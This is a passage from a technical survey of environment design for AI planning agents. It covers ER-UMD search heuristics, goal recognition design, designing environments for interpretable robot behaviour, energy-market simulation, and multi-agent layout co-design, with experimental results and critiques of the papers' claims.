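| Exploding Blocks World, 2 | 582.92 | 104.05 | 178.98 | 177.61 |
| Box World, 1 | 257.25 | 244.23 | 354.32 | 279.67 |
| Box World, 2 | – | 645.34 | – | 603.34 |

In Vacuum with a budget of 3, BFD with caching took a fifth of the time it took with the 2017 heuristic and a fortieth of the time exhaustive search took. In Elevators with a budget of 4, only the two caching variants solved any instances, and they solved 30%.

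The cache accounts for most of the gain. Relaxing the modification without padding was slower than the 2017 heuristic in most settings. In Elevators with a budget of 2, for example, it took 12.31 seconds, compared with 7.82 for the 2017 heuristic. Adding relaxation to padding reduced the time in Blocks World with a budget of 4 from 171.44 to 122.23 seconds, but slowed the search in Elevators.

Keren and colleagues also counted the nodes that each method examined. In Blocks World with a budget of 4, DesignComp examined about 794,577 design nodes on average, while BFD with padding and relaxation examined about 1,920. BFD examined slightly more nodes in total, with both methods well over a million, but most of BFD's nodes belonged to the agent's part of the problem. Design nodes usually take longer to evaluate because they are closer to the root of the search tree. DesignComp examines many design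 nodes several times, so the difference in the number of distinct designs is smaller than the difference in node counts.

Results in two domains don't support the paper's claims that the superiority of caching over BFD's other heuristics is "absolute" and that its benefit grows with problem size in all domains. In Exploding Blocks World with a budget of 2, padding was little more than a second faster than the 2017 heuristic, and BFD with relaxation of both the modification and the environment was slightly faster, at 175.23 seconds. DesignComp took only 104.05 seconds. In Box World with a budget of 1, both caching variants were slower than exhaustive search. With a budget of 2, padding was about 7% faster than DesignComp, and each solved 30% of the instances. The paper describes the Box World results for DesignComp and caching as similar.

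Earlier tests, reported in the 2018 workshop paper, had given weaker results. They covered 20 instances from four domains, with budgets of up to 3, and DesignComp was faster than BFD in most domains. In Blocks World with a budget of 3, BFD with padding went through 35,901 design nodes but computed only about 64 estimates, taking the rest from the cache. Even so, it took 41.6 seconds, against 37.6 for exhaustive search. In most domains, BFD expanded as many nodes as a blind search. Keren and her coauthors suggested that its estimates were uninformative there, a problem that caching does not fix.

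As in 2017, the average expected costs include only solved instances. In Exploding Blocks World, the average falls from 52.1 with a budget of 1 to 12.3 with a budget of 2 and 2.5 with a budget of 3. The methods solved every instance with the two smaller budgets, so the first drop reflects better designs. They solved only 40% with a budget of 3, so the second drop may be partly due to leaving out instances with higher costs. The running times for Vacuum with a budget of 3 cover at most 30% of the instances, because exhaustive search and DesignComp solved no more than that.

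### Skipping modifications in goal recognition design

GRD designers face the same problem of irrelevant modifications, but they aim to minimize WCD, not to help the agent. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2018), in *Strong Stubborn Sets for Efficient Goal Recognition Design*, worked out when a search can safely skip modifications. They gave a fuller account in *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (2019).

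Computing the WCD produces a pair of plans for different goals that take an observer the longest to tell apart. The search skips any modification that leaves both plans untouched, because the WCD cannot fall while that pair remains available. In the airport hall, it would skip a barrier in a corner that neither passenger crosses. The search finds a new worst-case pair after each modification, so a barrier it skips at first may become relevant later.

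Keren and colleagues prove that this still leads to an optimal design under three conditions:

- **Independence:** no modification enables or blocks another, and their order does not affect which paths hide the agent's goal.
- **Persistence:** adding modifications to a forbidden sequence never makes it permissible, and reordering a permitted sequence never makes it forbidden.
- **No new ambiguity:** no modification adds a path that hides the agent's goal.

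Modifications that restrict actions or refine the observer's sensors meet these conditions, as long as the designer keeps to a budget and does not make any goal more costly to reach. The safe modifications in ER-UMD add actions, but in GRD a new action could open a path shared by two goals and so increase the WCD.

In the ISS domain, a robot has to recognize which maintenance task an astronaut is doing on a spacecraft. With full observability, the search solved 120 problems with skipping and 60 without. On the problems both versions solved, skipping reduced the average number of sequences expanded from 40 to 7.9. Redesign did not reduce the WCD in any of these problems, so the benefit was a quicker proof that no permitted modification would help. The paper says that skipping solved more problems in every domain, but both versions solved 42 in the intrusion detection domain with full observability,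 and in Depots, a logistics domain, with low-resolution sensors, the search solved 23 with skipping and 25 without.

Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo (2024), in *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign*, later sped up the search much more by computing the agent's optimal plans once, before the search. Their program tests removing only actions that appear in those plans, and it finds the WCD by comparing how the plans begin. In four domains, it was about 40 to 110 times as fast as the code from the original 2014 work on GRD. They compared the two on new test problems because they could not obtain the original ones.

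## Other objectives and applications, 2020 to 2026

Little work from 2025 or 2026 seems to extend ER-UMD directly. Since 2019, Keren and others have mostly applied the idea of searching through modifications to other objectives, such as making a robot's behavior match what people expect. A separate group at the University of Cambridge has studied a problem very similar to ER-UMD, in which the agents learn their policies by trial and error.

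### Matching what people expect of a robot

*Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (Kulkarni, Sreedharan, Keren and colleagues, 2020) considers a robot waiter that serves two booths. Customers expect it to pass between the tables, but it cannot, so it takes a detour that looks odd to them. The designer therefore has to change their expectations. Two barriers make it obvious that the direct way is closed, so the detour looks sensible.

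The method uses two planning models, one of what the robot can do and one of what a person believes it can do. A plan's inexplicability score is e^|c − c\*|, where c is the plan's cost according to the person's model and c\* is the cost of the best plan in that model. If the person expects 6 steps and sees 8, the score is e², or about 7.4. A plan that the person believes impossible has an infinite score.

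The designer minimizes a weighted sum of the inexplicability score, the cost of the modifications and the cost of the robot's plans. Without the last term, the best design might be to lock the robot in a cage, because it could then do nothing unexpected.

Kulkarni and colleagues also account for repetition. The designer makes a modification only once, while the robot must carry out a longer plan every time, but people gradually stop noticing odd behavior. The model multiplies the expected score by a factor γ below 1 with each repetition, so T repetitions count as (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) times the first. With γ = 0.9, ten repetitions count as about 6.5, and the total can never exceed 10.

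Repetition can therefore make redesign more or less worthwhile. In the restaurant, the barriers were not worth adding for a single visit but were worth adding for ten. In Driverlog, a delivery domain, the modifications made the robot's plans longer. Over 50 repetitions, this extra work outweighed the surprise, which faded with repetition, so the best design was to change nothing.

The breadth-first search tries small sets of modifications before larger ones and solves a planning problem for each. Kulkarni and colleagues ran it on 20 design problems in each of three domains. For tasks performed once, the average inexplicability score fell by 85% in Blocks World, 59% in a grid domain and 29% in Driverlog. The cost of the robot's plans rose by 8% to 10% in Blocks World and Driverlog and stayed the same in the grid. The search reached its 30-minute limit in Blocks World and the grid, so better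 designs may exist.

The averages should be read with some caution because the score is exponential. In the grid domain, the average before redesign was 3,572 with a standard deviation of 12,044, so a few extreme problems dominate it. The experiments simulated people's beliefs, such as that a robot can move diagonally, and had no human participants. In practice, many of the modifications would amount to telling people a rule.

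*Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan, 2024) compares only the final result with what the person expected. In its example, a person asks a greenhouse robot to water some plants and expects it to use a watering pail, but it uses a hose, splashes the heat lamps and starts a fire. The robot achieves the stated goal, but the final state differs from the expected one in facts that the person never thought to mention. The goal state divergence is the set of these facts.

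The designer knows what the person believes about the robot but not which plan the person has in mind. Sikes and colleagues therefore compute the smallest and greatest number of differing facts over all pairs of plans, one from each model. If the greatest is 0, no mismatch is possible. This standard is demanding because it includes plans that nobody would consider. Moving the hose to the far end of the greenhouse makes no difference because the robot could still fetch it, so the designer has to remove the hose.

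Like DesignComp, their method turns the design question into a planning problem that starts with design actions. The person's expected plan comes next, then the robot's plan, then a fact-by-fact comparison of the two final states. The algorithm searches for the smallest set of modifications that lets the final states match, then checks whether a mismatch is still possible. If so, it rules out that set and tries another. The modifications in this version add or remove facts about the starting state.

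In four of five test domains, the method was roughly four to five times as fast as checking every set of modifications. A typical problem in Depots took 86 seconds instead of 449. In Logistics, the method was only about 1.5 times as fast. Because Sikes and colleagues built the problems so that five modifications would always be enough, the tests measure speed but provide little evidence of how often a designer could remove real mismatches.

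### Recognizing the goals of people

GRD, which modifies an environment so that agents reveal their goals early, had mostly dealt with agents that act optimally or waste a limited number of steps. People often deviate from the best plan in more systematic ways. *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (Kasumba, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which Keren also coauthored, allows any model of behavior, including a neural network trained on human moves. The paper measures WCD on the path the model predicts for each goal, whereas the 2014 measure covers every optimal path.

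They trained a neural network to predict the WCD of candidate designs instead of computing it for each one. For training data, they generated 150,000 random grids and computed the WCD of each. The network's gradient indicates how changing each cell would affect the predicted WCD. The search repeatedly makes the valid change with the strongest gradient until it stops improving. A penalty on modifications replaces a fixed design budget, so the designer tries several penalties to find designs with different numbers of modifications.

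On 6 × 6 grids, the learned method reduced the WCD about as much as exhaustive search and, with the largest budget, took 0.2 seconds instead of 2. On 13 × 13 grids, exhaustive search and the 2014 pruning method needed more than an hour for a single grid. The learned method still worked and reduced the WCD more than greedy search, which picks the best single modification at each step. It also handled designs that unblock as well as block cells, and a cooking game in which the designer moves ingredients and equipment and the agent's goal is a recipe.

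The faster method does not guarantee an optimal design. The network's predictions contain errors, and a search that makes one change at a time can miss changes that help only in combination, such as removing the two chairs that block the robot's shortcut. Results on the small grids suggest that the loss is minor there, but exhaustive search was too slow to check this on the large ones. The running times also exclude creating the training data, which is worthwhile only if the designer has many similar environments to improve.

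Kasumba and colleagues then tested the designs on people. First, 200 online workers played 15 navigation games each. A network trained on their moves predicted 84% of the moves of workers not in its training data, compared with 71% for a model that assumed shortest paths. In a second experiment, 200 workers navigated 30 grids, each worker seeing either the original grids or one of three redesigned versions.

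On the grids redesigned with the learned model of human behavior, workers heading for different goals shared the fewest moves, and a program inferred their goals most accurately from partial paths. The program used the same behavior model as the redesign, which may have favored these grids, but the count of shared moves does not depend on that model. Each worker saw only their own goal, with the other shown as a blocked cell, so the experiment does not show how people behave when they know about both.

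### Sensors and energy grids

In a 2023 research statement, *Better Environments for Better AI*, Keren described two projects at the Technion. In the first, a team of robots with limited sensing and communication works in an unfamiliar place. The designer decides where to put sensors and what information the robots should share so they can complete their task. The second concerns electricity grids in which independent producers and consumers share limited resources. The designer looks for the distribution of resources that maximizes individual revenue while maintaining the quality of the supply.

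The statement gives no results for either project. An undated Technion page on Keren's research also lists the aim of automating design for collaboration between agents, with guarantees on the quality of the designs.

The later energy papers deal with related problems but focus on control and pricing. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Energy Networks*, Keren, Essayeh and colleagues (2024) survey methods in which several agents learn by trial and error to manage appliances, voltage or electricity trading. They point to inconsistent problem definitions, too little real-world data and a lack of standard simulators. They also doubt that existing methods will work beyond the small case studies used to train them.

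*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Modeling, Simulating, and Optimizing Energy Markets* (Levy, Segev and colleagues, 2026) introduces Energy-Net, an open-source simulator, and draws on a collaboration with NOGA, Israel's electricity system operator. In the model, the operator decides how much power to generate and at what prices to buy and sell it. Households with solar panels and batteries respond by using, storing or trading electricity, which affects the operator's best choice.

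This is closer to Zhang and Parkes's policy teaching than to ER-UMD. The operator and the households don't share a reward, because the operator wants to minimize the system's total cost and each household wants to maximize its own profit. Prices also change what the households earn, not what they can do.

### One search for many objectives

In her 2023 statement, Keren also set a longer-term aim of developing a general framework that could combine objectives she had treated separately, such as goal recognition and agent performance.

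In 2024, Pozanco and colleagues, working independently of Keren, introduced General Environment Redesign (GER), which uses the same search to optimize any of eight measures, but only one at a time. They leave combining measures to future work. Two measures concern how early an observer can recognize an agent's goal or plan, two concern how long the goal or plan stays hidden, and four concern the agent's distance from chosen places.

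Pozanco and colleagues use an example with the same geometry as the airport hall. The WCD of the open hall is already 4, so a designer maximizing the WCD to protect privacy would leave the hall unchanged. But a passenger can still reveal the destination immediately by stepping sideways. Pozanco and colleagues instead measure the earliest point at which an optimal route can reveal the goal. Removing four moves forces every passenger to walk straight ahead first, which raises this measure from 0 to 4.

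The distance measures could also help an airport operator who wants passengers to pass near shops, or an evacuation planner who wants people to stay away from danger. In the example, removing two moves brings a passenger bound for one gate closer to the other gate, reducing the average distance from 5 steps to 3.86.

GER searches breadth-first and keeps the best design found so far. It uses no estimates, so a new objective does not require a new proof, whereas BFD needs an admissible heuristic and GRD pruning relies on conditions specific to WCD. Given unlimited time and memory, GER finds the best value with the fewest removals. In the experiments, it had 15 minutes per problem and considered at most 1,000 of the agent's plans, so its designs were not guaranteed to be optimal. It improved about 16% of the problems for the recognition and privacy measures and 27.5% for the distance measures.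 In the other cases, either no removal would have helped or the search ran out of time.

The reported speed advantage over the 2014 GRD method applies only to WCD, one of the eight measures. GER also assumes deterministic outcomes and can only remove actions, so it cannot replace the ER-UMD algorithms.

### Optimizing layouts and policies together

The Cambridge group began with teams of robots that get in each other's way. *Environment Optimization for Multi-Agent Navigation* (Gao and Prorok, 2022) rearranges obstacles so that the robots reach their destinations by efficient routes. The total area of the obstacles and the robots' navigation program stay the same. The search uses reinforcement learning to adjust the layout policy according to how well the robots do.

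Gao and Prorok prove that a layout in which every robot arrives without a collision exists if the free area outside the start and destination zones is at least

2 · n · d · r,

where n is the number of robots, d the greatest distance between the two zones and r the radius of the largest robot. Each robot needs at most a straight corridor of length d and width 2r, and the designer can move obstacles out of these corridors. Ten robots with a radius of 0.25 meters and a greatest distance of 20 meters would need 100 square meters. The proof also requires enough space between the robots' starting positions and between their destinations. It shows that a workable layout exists, but not that the learning method will find it or that the routes will be the shortest possible.

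In 2023 Gao and Prorok began training the layout generator and the robots' policies alternately. Li, Amir and Prorok (2025), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Environment Co-Design with Diffusion Models*, replaced this with Diffusion Co-Design (DiCoDe), which trains both on the same simulations. Its objective, to find the environment and policy that together produce the highest expected reward, has the same form as ER-UMD's. DiCoDe has no limit on the number of modifications, only rules about which layouts are valid.

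There are about 10^53 ways to place 50 obstacles on a 16 × 16 grid, far too many to search one modification at a time. DiCoDe instead generates layouts with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into a finished layout in many small steps. Li and colleagues first train it on random valid layouts. A second network, the environment critic, then predicts how much reward the agents would earn in a layout, and its predictions steer each step toward layouts with higher predicted reward. Another operation moves the result to the nearest valid layout, for example by separating overlapping shelves.

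The best layout changes as the agents learn, so the critic has to be updated along with them. Li and colleagues train it to match the reward estimates that the agents' learning algorithm already produces. These estimates use information from every step of a simulation and vary less by chance than the total reward from a single run.

The table shows average rewards after training. The earlier joint method used 2.5 to 4 times as much simulation as DiCoDe, and the fixed layouts were random.

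| Task | DiCoDe | Earlier joint method | Fixed random layout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse, 50 shelves | 12.1 | 8.7 | 9.6 |
| Wind farm, 2 turbines | 490 | 485 | 442 |
| Wind farm, 8 turbines | 370 | 323 | 325 |
| Wind farm, 16 turbines | 282 | 254 | 256 |
| Navigation, 16 obstacles | 2.29 | 1.92 | 2.24 |

In the warehouse, robots carried packages between shelves and delivery points of the same color. DiCoDe learned to put shelves near the matching delivery points and keep the edges clear, and the robots delivered 26% more packages than in a random layout. A real warehouse would already have a planned layout, so the gain there could be smaller.

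DiCoDe can arrange 50 shelves at once, but Li and colleagues provide no theoretical guarantees for it, so its result can be compared with those of other methods but its distance from the optimum is unknown. BFD can prove that its design is the best available, though in the 2019 experiments it often ran out of time with budgets of only 3 or 4 modifications.

Those comparisons also show that diffusion is not always necessary. When Li and colleagues replaced it with simple gradient descent, the warehouse reward fell from 12.1 to 9.3, but the reward with 16 turbines fell only from 282 to 280. In the navigation task, the reward was 2.29 with either method, barely above the 2.24 of a fixed random layout.
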